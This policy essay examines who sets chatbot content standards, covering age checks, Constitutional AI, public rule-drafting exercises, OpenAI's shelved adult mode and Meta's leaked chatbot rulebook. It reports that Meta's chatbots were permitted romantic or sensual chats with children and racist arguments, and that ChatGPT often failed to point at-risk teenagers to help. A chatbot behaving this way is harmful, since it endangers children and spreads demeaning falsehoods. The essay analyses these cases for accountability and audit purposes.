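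SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* records that the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law by six votes to three in June 2025, finding that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally. Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, called proving one's age a "modest burden". Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law should have faced the strictest form of review because it obstructed adults' access to constitutionally protected speech based on its content. The Court had been less accommodating in 2004, when it considered Congress's own attempt to protect children online in *Ashcroft*. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a less stringent test to the Texas law.

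A general chatbot probably produces too little sexual material to meet the Texas threshold, but OpenAI varies its standard by age anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said that the company would automatically place users in a teen version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimated that they were under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that this version is a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate model. The age estimate draws on the account's age, when and how the person uses it, the topics they discuss and their stated age. The rules for this version bar first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it isn't graphic, and teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

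Any such estimate will miss some minors and mistake some adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors. A system that catches 90 per cent of them and mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors would put 135 accounts in the teen version, and a third of these would belong to adults. If the company treated everyone it was unsure about as a teenager, it might catch 98 per cent of minors but misplace 20 per cent of adults. About two thirds of the accounts in the teen version would then belong to adults. Our novelist could be one of them and would have to prove their age to get out.

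### What outside testers found

The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media. It tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version in August 2026, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally withheld instructions for suicide and self-harm. After the launch, however, it failed to suggest outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought a teenager needed it. Testers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert.

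According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI disputed the results, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The testers received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. That pattern fits OpenAI's explanation equally well, because older accounts would have had time to link. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a day would show which explanation is correct. But even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account in an emergency may wrongly believe that alerts are already working.

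The Institute also found that accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI answered that its system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection, though less than in the teen version. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) to default to the under-18 version when the company was not confident about someone's age.

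The testers and OpenAI disagreed partly about what the product was for. Teenagers could leave the study periods their parents had set, which the testers counted as a failure and OpenAI described as intentional. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. Common Sense Media therefore has little obvious reason to be harsh on OpenAI.

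Age is an unusually easy characteristic to build a standard around because it is a matter of fact, official documents record it, and most people accept that children need more protection. None of this holds for membership of a cultural or moral community, so a company should expect more mistakes if it tries to infer membership from someone's conversations.

### Objections to varying the standard

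Defaults based on location risk stereotyping people. Zhang and colleagues found people with traditional and secular preferences in all five countries, and Saakyan and colleagues found that culture explains little about how strict a rater is. An Indian user who gets religious advice because of their IP address may well be an atheist. Sorensen found that grouping raters by the values implied by their earlier judgements made them much easier to predict than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. A company could therefore base defaults on each user's values instead, but it would have to collect and store evidence of their moral views. Asking users what they want is less intrusive, and a country default does less harm if users can easily change it.

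A local default can also enforce a majority's prejudice. If most adults in a country disapprove of homosexuality, a chatbot that follows them might write a love scene between a man and a woman but refuse the same scene between two men. Letting users change the setting would help a gay novelist, but only if that option is available in the novelist's country. A company can also set limits that no local default may cross, much as *Jenkins* limited what a Georgia jury could condemn. For example, it could require that a scene's rating not depend on the characters' sex. People in that country could fairly complain that a foreign company had overruled them. Their complaint has some merit when the issue is how explicit a scene may be, but much less when local opinion would deny one group of adults what everyone else gets.

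Some critics worry that separate standards would isolate groups, with religious and secular users each hearing only answers that suit them. This matters more for political questions than for a sex scene or a message of condolence. But a single default also hides views. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the models seldom offered traditional answers. None of these studies measured whether tailored chatbots make people less familiar with their neighbours' opinions. Until someone does, a company could tailor tone and explicitness while presenting several views on contested public questions, which it can do without knowing who is asking.

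The most serious risk is state censorship. Once a company can vary answers by country, a government can ask it to do so, and the company can no longer say that the change is technically impractical. Censorship is especially easy with a filter that reads a supplied policy, since a censor only needs to add a paragraph. A state could also adapt methods for estimating age from conversations to estimate religion or political loyalty.

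Keeping one standard for every country offers only limited protection against government restrictions, however. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok when they objected to it, and DeepSeek's restrictions on discussing Tiananmen Square reached users far outside China. Separate national versions would have confined that censorship to China, but they would also make it easier for other governments to demand censorship of their own. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much a government values access to the chatbot, because a government willing to lose access can block it whatever the company has built.

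User settings are somewhat harder for a government to exploit, since the user normally controls them. But a company can lock them, as OpenAI has done for teenagers, and a government could require the same lock on adults' accounts.

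## Writing the rules down and asking the public

A company that offers several defaults still has to decide what each one permits. In 2022, much of that decision came from raters' choices. AI companies have since moved part of it into written rules, which a language model applies when it compares answers. Outsiders can read and dispute written rules more easily than the habits of 40 raters, which they cannot see. But whoever drafts the rules now has much of the power that raters had. Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with letting the public help draft them.

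### Training on written rules

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a four-step method, in December 2022. The name refers to the list of principles, or constitution, that the model applies.

1. **The model revises its own answers.** Researchers send it requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The model answers, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
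2. **A model compares answers.** It receives two answers to one request, along with a principle that begins "Choose the response that", and picks one.
3. **The researchers train a reward model** on these choices and on human raters' choices about helpfulness.
4. **They train the chatbot against the reward model**, as in ordinary RLHF.

If the principle in the second step favours the less offensive answer, the novelist will probably get a tamer scene, even though no person compared two scenes.

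OpenAI described a related method, *deliberative alignment*, in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to work out which rule applies before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, so this stage needs no human-written or human-labelled answers.

Raters still matter, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. Anthropic's May 2025 system card showed that the company still used them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model told only to apply the Model Spec had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI added that different behaviours need different training techniques, and that the Spec is not a full account of its training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of published documents on six model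 families, observes that researchers have paid far less attention to the values and data behind alignment than to the computing techniques. Raters probably have the least influence on flat prohibitions, which are easy to write down, and the most on matters of taste, such as when a love scene becomes too explicit.

### OpenAI's rules on sex and offence

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and businesses cannot override rules at the top two levels, but they can change many of those below. A user who asks ChatGPT for an insulting "roast" should get one, because the rule against abuse has low authority.

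The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October absolutely forbids only one kind of sexual content, that involving minors. The rule on erotica is at system level, so the novelist cannot switch it off. It tells models not to write erotica "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who wants a steamy story about sex on a train. In the approved reply, the model declines to be explicit and instead writes a story full of sexual tension.

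The rule and the example leave it unclear whether ChatGPT should write the novelist's scene. A novel is an artistic context, but the example's short story about a train presumably is too. The novelist would have a stronger case after writing a rough explicit draft, because the rules let models transform sensitive material that the user supplies. ChatGPT could then edit or translate the scene, even though it would not have written it.

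OpenAI forbids praise for violent extremism but allows factual or critical discussion of it. The October 2025 version of its rules also covers countries whose laws require a model to leave something out. The model must tell the user, in every affected answer, what kind of information is missing and why. This would show users when a state is censoring answers, unless the government also banned the notice.

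OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version adds a default on following relevant social norms. That leaves open whose norms are relevant when a novelist in Jakarta uses a chatbot made in San Francisco. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

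OpenAI's staff write all this. The company says dozens of them have contributed text, and that they can often agree once they spell out the trade-offs precisely. That is encouraging, but people who chose to work for the same company would probably agree more easily than its users would.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's original 2023 constitution was a list of short principles. Some were instructions to choose the answer that a non-Western audience would be less likely to find harmful or offensive. A model applying such a principle has to predict that audience's reaction, much as an American juror has to predict the average person's. But the juror lives among those people, and the small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested were poor at imitating other cultures.

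Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is a long essay, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell with several colleagues. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on child sexual abuse material. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh possible harm against goods such as creative expression. A business can, for example, ask for depictions of violence in fiction. Anthropic also wants Claude to be fair to people with very different worldviews on culturally contested subjects and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

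None of this settles the novelist's request. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from the constitution, prohibited sexually explicit content. Someone who read only the constitution, where Anthropic expresses respect for creative work, could reasonably expect Claude to write the scene.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they gathered the principles and what happened when they trained a model on them.

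A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not allow it. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and contribute their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add new ones. They contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

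**Threshold.** Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported a statement, it would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the threshold, which was 0.723. If support were equal in both groups, the statement would need about 85 per cent in each to pass.

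The researchers chose that figure to match Anthropic's constitution, not on any democratic principle. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and they thought training was more likely to work if the public version was about as long. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model.

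Multiplying the shares protects a minority from being outvoted if the minority is large and distinct enough for the software to identify it as a group. It also keeps contested questions out of the constitution. Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree that a chatbot should write explicit scenes for adults. The statement scores 0.36. The opposite statement would score no more than 0.06 if nobody voted for both. The constitution would contain neither, so the model would have to answer the novelist using its other principles and whatever it had learned earlier. The method is good at finding existing agreement, but it doesn't settle the disputed questions on which companies most need a public decision.

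### What the public's rules changed

The public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on avoiding bad behaviour. Anthropic borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the public mostly used its own words.

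Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which include age, religion and disability.

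Paid raters also compared the models in conversation. They found no reliable difference in helpfulness but slightly favoured Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons out of 100. The experiment was about replacing a company's principles with the public's, but the researchers still relied on raters to judge which model was safer.

Some refusals did change. The model with Anthropic's principles declined to say whether the moon landing was faked, while the public model explained why it was real. But the public model declined political opinion questions more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think its principles about impartiality explain both results. They chose some test questions specifically to bring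 out differences, so the moon landing example shows that rules can change an answer, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### A thousand people rank ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI started with finished answers and derived rules from them. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but it conceded that month that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It published the results of a fuller exercise in August 2025.

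OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each was given 5 to 20 requests on which opinions were likely to differ, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers by their own preferences and explained why. They also scored criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

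Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one sample request that is very close to the novelist's, for a "steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, explicit language OK".

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

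The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence about the Spec than it seems. The model that ranked the answers had already learned from human preferences, so it might have agreed with many participants even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and comparing the levels of agreement. The average also includes subjects on which people were always likely to agree, such as whether a chatbot should be honest, so it hides the results on subjects where a community standard matters most.

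OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the second method would not work for a million participants, because a researcher could not read all their responses.

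### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's results, describes one change they adopted. The Spec already allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, and the October 2025 version clarifies that this applies whatever the topic, even if the writing is about a particular politician, party or campaign.

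OpenAI declined two proposals that would have changed more. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI thought the risk of mass manipulation was too great. A large share of participants also wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said the proposal matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first.

There is good reason not to treat the vote on erotica as final. Participants judged each answer alone and, as OpenAI points out, did not have to consider children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have asked about those trade-offs, for instance whether people would still allow erotica if the age check let through one child in fifty. Many people want the novella, but without such a question OpenAI doesn't know what risk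 they would accept to get it.

More than a year after the exercise, ChatGPT still restricted erotica, as A Crítica reported.

### How much power the public had

Participants had more control over the agenda in Anthropic's experiment because they could write principles about anything, though the starting statements and the moderators partly limited this. In OpenAI's exercise, staff chose the requests and supplied the answers, and participants reviewed those instead of the Spec itself. A participant who thought OpenAI should have no rule on erotica could say so only in a comment.

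Concrete answers have an advantage over abstract principles, because almost everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about whether an explicit scene is disrespectful. Huang and colleagues recognise this and suggest showing future participants examples of what a model would do. The best design would probably let people propose rules and then show them how each rule would change the model's answers.

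Neither company promised to adopt the result. Anthropic trained its public model for research, but in March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. OpenAI put some changes into the September 2025 Spec but never asked participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. In Coyne's terms, both groups of participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

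OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept a change to a rule with high authority. This gave participants the least influence over the rules they could not change themselves. A user who dislikes a low-level default on tone can change it, but the novelist would have to persuade OpenAI to change a system-level rule on erotica.

Outsiders can check some of this, because both teams published their participants' responses and anyone can compare successive versions of the Model Spec. Showing that a change in the rules changed a model is much harder. Huang and colleagues admit that they had no direct measure of whether their models followed the principles. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. It reported that compliance had improved over time, but the tests measure whether models follow OpenAI's rules, not whether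 they do what the public asked for.

An auditor could send the requests from the public exercise to models from before and after September 2025 and check whether the newer models' answers are closer to the ones participants preferred. This gets harder as companies withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, though developers could still use it at the time.

In its release notes, OpenAI credits the public exercise for some of the September 2025 changes but doesn't mention it for any of the three later updates, up to August 2026. In March 2026 the company still said it was investing in such exercises. Because OpenAI revises the document several times a year, one consultation cannot keep it current.

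### Discretion under written rules

Even a rule that the whole public supported would need someone to interpret it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Maarten Buyl and colleagues use the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom raters and models have in deciding which answer is better. They take the idea from legal theory, where scholars have long studied what judges do when principles conflict or fail to settle a case.

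Buyl and colleagues measure discretion by asking a language model which of two answers each principle favours. If all the relevant principles favour the same answer and a rater picks the other, the rater has departed from the rules. If the principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one they put first. Over many comparisons, this produces a ranking of principles for the raters, and another for any model that learned from them.

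For the novelist's request, helpfulness and creative freedom favour the explicit scene, while a principle against sexual content favours the tamer one. Someone who picks the tamer scene has put the principle against sexual content above the other two, although no document may have told them to. Buyl and colleagues found that people do use this freedom, sometimes choosing against principles that all agree, and that models trained on their choices end up with different priorities. A company can therefore publish its principles, train a chatbot on ratings made under them, and find that the chatbot ranks them differently from both its staff and its raters. These measurements depend on the language model interpreting each principle correctly, and OpenAI's 80 per cent figure has the same weakness.

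Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles entirely to the model, since they chose each public principle separately and never asked participants which should prevail. OpenAI's levels of authority settle conflicts between a higher rule and a lower one, but not what a single rule means. For example, whoever applies the exception for contexts where erotica is "appropriate" must decide which contexts qualify.

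OpenAI compares the problem to a constitution and case law. General principles cannot cover every situation, so people also need rulings on particular cases. The Spec's worked examples act as those rulings, but there are few of them, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the October 2026 version have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The story about the train is more useful because a reasonable person could have decided it either way. OpenAI could add a similar example for the novelist, in which an adult describes the novel, explains where the scene belongs and asks for it to be explicit.

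## Naming who answers for the standard

A novelist who asks why a chatbot refused to write a scene might hear that the community would object, that raters preferred the tamer version, or that the company's rules forbid it. All three answers could be true, but none identifies a person who could have decided otherwise.

### How "the community" gives cover

Obscenity law is the clearest example of what Albert means by calling the word "community" a cover for unaccountable decisions. The justices could not agree on a definition of obscenity, so they left the decision to juries. Jurors were supposed to report what their community thought, but after *Hamling* the judge did not have to define that community and nobody had to consult it. A publisher who lost could hardly say whether the justices, the jurors or the community had found the book too explicit.

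In Albert's view, this let courts avoid admitting that the state favoured some speakers over others. The Supreme Court distinguished "normal, healthy" sexual desire from a "shameful or morbid" interest in sex, and only the second counts as prurient. Albert points to state cases as late as the 1990s in which courts found material about two men obscene, when similar material about a man and a woman would probably not have caused a scandal. Raters can make the same distinction between two love scenes, and a company that trains a model on their choices can call the result a community standard.

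Payment companies now forbid much sexual material that is far milder than anything American courts have recently found obscene. They have sent pornography producers and websites lists of forbidden words and acts. Their rules commonly prohibit even the appearance of intoxication, or a plot involving hypnosis, because it suggests a lack of consent. Nobody at these companies has to consider a work as a whole or publish a judgment. Albert suggests that these rules could change the law, because jurors' idea of healthy sexuality depends partly on the erotic material they can see. That is speculative, but Linz and colleagues found something similar in Charlotte, where residents seemed to infer their neighbours' opinions from arrests.

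Some of the card networks' rules openly refer to the reputation of the networks' own brands, and the networks don't claim to speak for a community. They are more candid than the courts were, but a filmmaker whose work they reject is no better off. It therefore isn't enough for a company to admit that the standard is its own, and someone must also be required to give reasons for it.

### Agency laundering

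Philosophers use the term *agency laundering* for making a decision oneself but attributing it to a process. It is close to what Coyne calls misattribution, which means misdescribing the raters' role to the public.

Suppose a company instructs its raters to mark every explicit scene as harmful, then tells a novelist that its raters found her scene harmful. The statement is true, but the raters only applied the company's rule. If the company would have corrected, replaced or ignored raters who answered differently, the decision was the company's.

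By this test, a company that actually lets a representative panel's decisions bind it is not laundering its agency when it credits the panel, though it still has to answer for how it chose the panel and worded the question. A company that says nothing about who decided isn't laundering its agency either, but its silence may leave users just as uninformed as laundering would.

### OpenAI's adult mode

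In October 2025, Sam Altman promised erotica for verified adults, citing a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says he made the announcement without telling his staff. OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to early 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts it had chosen, about its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT. The council unanimously opposed the plan, but OpenAI continued working on it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access the mode. One member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

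The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's engineers also struggled to safely allow sexual content in models built to avoid it. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models wrote about incest and bestiality as well, and this was difficult to filter out.

The age checks were unreliable as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would have classed about 12 million of them as adults, though only some would have asked for erotica. OpenAI said its error rate was within the industry's normal range.

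Some employees doubted that the adult chatbot suited OpenAI's mission, and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that a senior employee left over it. Investors saw a risk to the company's reputation and little to gain. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had alarmed them.

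In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely and said it first wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. The project still had no launch date in September, when A Crítica reported on it.

The company's own standard prevailed both times. Altman's announcement matched what many people in OpenAI's public exercise had asked for two months earlier, but the press accounts of the reversal describe no role for raters or the public. At the reported rate, the age check would have missed about one child in eight, and knowing this might have changed some participants' minds.

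It is harder to say whose objection was decisive. The advisers apparently had little influence on their own, since work continued for about two months after their unanimous warning. According to The Next Web, the investors may have been decisive. But the press accounts rely partly on unnamed insiders, and the technical problems and objections overlapped, so outsiders cannot separate their effects.

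OpenAI presented the postponement as its own decision, so it did not hide who was responsible. Its reason deserves more scrutiny. Research can show how many users become attached to a chatbot that writes erotica, but somebody still has to decide how many is too many. Unless OpenAI says what finding would allow the project to resume, it can keep waiting for evidence without having to defend the refusal to the novelist.

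### Meta's chatbot standards

Reuters obtained Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and reported on it in August 2025. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to a Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. A chatbot could tell children that they were attractive, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also let chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as they added that the claim was untrue.

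According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed it was authentic. After Reuters asked questions, the company removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the new version.

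In a statement that Fox News quoted, Meta said its policies prohibited sexualising children, and it distinguished them from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" by teams considering hypothetical cases. It called the examples in question errors. This defence is weak because examples show contractors how to apply a policy. A contractor who read that a reply was acceptable would have had little reason to mark it as harmful. Senator Markey's office also pointed out that the examples repeatedly involved children, although Meta supposedly barred children from its platforms.

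Court documents from New Mexico include more detail about who decided. The state's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and some of the company's internal messages became public in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

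According to the summary of a meeting the next month, Mark Zuckerberg wanted to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. According to another message, he did want to block romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but the AI team's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

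Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and the filing contained no message written by Zuckerberg. An employee's statement that the chief executive had decided is better evidence than an appeal to the community, but it is still second-hand, and managers can also use a chief executive's name to avoid responsibility.

Meta's managers set the standard over the objections of some of the company's safety staff. Contractors received it as an instruction, and the public had no say in it before the leak.

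### What officials did about Meta

The day after the report, Hawley (2025), a US senator who chaired a subcommittee on crime, demanded documents from Meta and announced an investigation. Four days later, Senator Schatz's office (2025) released a letter complaining that it was unclear what Meta's revisions involved. Forty-four state attorneys general also wrote to demand stronger protection for children. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, Zuckerberg declined to testify at a Senate hearing in September, though Meta handed over some material.

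Meta meanwhile made what it called interim changes. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta limited teenagers to chatbot characters for education and creativity, and that a spokesperson admitted the earlier guidelines were inadequate. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its companion chatbots until it could build a new version.

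The New Mexico case went to trial the following month. The jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. Jurors had to estimate how many young people had used Meta's platforms because they did not know the risks. The penalty was for misleading people about those platforms, not for breaching a community's standard of decency.

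In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that he also ordered limits on how Meta's chatbots interact with children. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

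Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) argues that judges do not understand the trade-offs in software design and that another judge might impose the opposite rules. This is a serious objection to court orders about time limits or the display of "likes", where researchers dispute the evidence of harm. It is a weaker objection to orders about romantic conversations with children, which Meta itself says it should never have allowed.

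### What an auditor should be able to obtain

Outsiders learned through a leak and a lawsuit how Meta had set its standard. An auditor shouldn't have to wait for either. Six kinds of record would show who decided that a chatbot should refuse the novelist's scene.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | What companies have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Who the raters were, and which applicants the company rejected | Whether people who accept explicit fiction had any say | OpenAI and Anthropic gave some details in 2022; Anthropic's May 2025 system card gave no numbers or countries |
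| Their instructions and worked examples | Whether they gave their own views or applied a company rule | OpenAI described its instructions in 2022; Meta's standards leaked |
| How often they disagreed, by subject | Whether the refusal rests on a consensus or a narrow majority | OpenAI gave an overall figure in 2022 |
| The aggregation rule and the training settings | Whether a small majority became an almost certain refusal | Research papers describe some older models |
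| Who could overrule the raters, and how often they did | Whether the raters had any authority | OpenAI says who approves its Model Spec, but this covers rules, not individual ratings |
| The record of changes | When the refusal began, who wanted it and why | OpenAI publishes successive versions of the Model Spec; Meta withheld its revised standards |

Even where technical reports describe how a company used its raters, Coyne finds that the reasons for its choices are often partial or missing.

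In his letter to Meta, Hawley asked for roughly half of the items on this list. He requested every draft and regional version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, the known exceptions, and documents showing who had changed the rules, when and why. He also asked which changes Meta had made in its products, which matters because a company can correct a document without retraining a model. But he did not ask who the evaluators were, how often they disagreed or how Meta combined their answers. Those questions matter more for the novelist's scene than for a plainly indefensible rule, because reasonable people disagree about the scene and the outcome may depend on who the company asked.

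The law requires less than this. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and the origin of their data, and to give regulators that documentation on request. A regulator could use this requirement to ask about raters, but the Act doesn't specifically require a company to record how often raters disagreed or who overruled them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels in it, but they don't have to disclose who supplied the labels.

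European law requires more disclosure from social media. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must publish how many people moderate content in each EU language, and those moderators' qualifications and training. A similar rule for chatbots would cover the first row of the table without naming anyone.

### Why the company should answer

The company chooses the raters, writes their instructions, combines their answers and decides how strongly to train on them. A rater who prefers the tamer of two scenes cannot know that training may turn a modest majority among raters into near-certain refusal by the model. Only the company can see the whole process and change it, so it should answer for the result even when every rater acted in good faith.

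Chatbot companies also have less room than platforms to blame others. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. She thinks the legal consequences are unsettled but the moral difference is clear. Users still bear some responsibility for what they request and publish, but they did not set the default.

A company could name an official who signs each major rule and must explain it. In the novelist's case, the official would have to say whether the refusal rests on evidence about readers, fear that children will get through the age check, or concern for the company's reputation. Protecting its reputation is a legitimate business reason, but a company should not describe it as public opinion.

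### Objections to full disclosure

Raters have a right to privacy. In a pool of 40 people, a table that breaks down answers by country, age and sex could identify someone who approved an explicit scene. The company can publish broad totals and let an auditor see the detailed records in confidence.

Precise rules can also help people evade a filter, because anyone who knows which words trigger a refusal can avoid them. This is a good reason to keep the details of a filter for weapons or child abuse material secret, but it hardly applies to the number of raters or the aggregation rule. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that he understood why Meta's document was confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot should behave.

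Companies may regard their instructions as trade secrets, since they pay heavily for good training data. When Senator Hawley extended his inquiry to other AI companies, he offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for this material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. Such an agreement would protect a company from its competitors while letting an investigator check its claims.

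The hardest objection is that if staff expect every draft and message to become public, they may stop recording their doubts, leaving the next investigator with nothing to find. Sinha put his objection in writing, and it later became evidence against his employer. A routine audit should therefore require less than Hawley asked for. It could require the final decision, the main objections and the reason for overruling them, and leave rough drafts private unless there is evidence of serious harm.

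Disclosure to politicians carries another risk. An official who can see which answers a company's raters disputed knows where to apply pressure, and the US government has already set ideological conditions for the models it buys. An independent auditor who reads the records privately and publishes only the findings would reduce that risk, provided neither the company nor the government can choose the auditor alone.

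## Letting people challenge a refusal or a rule

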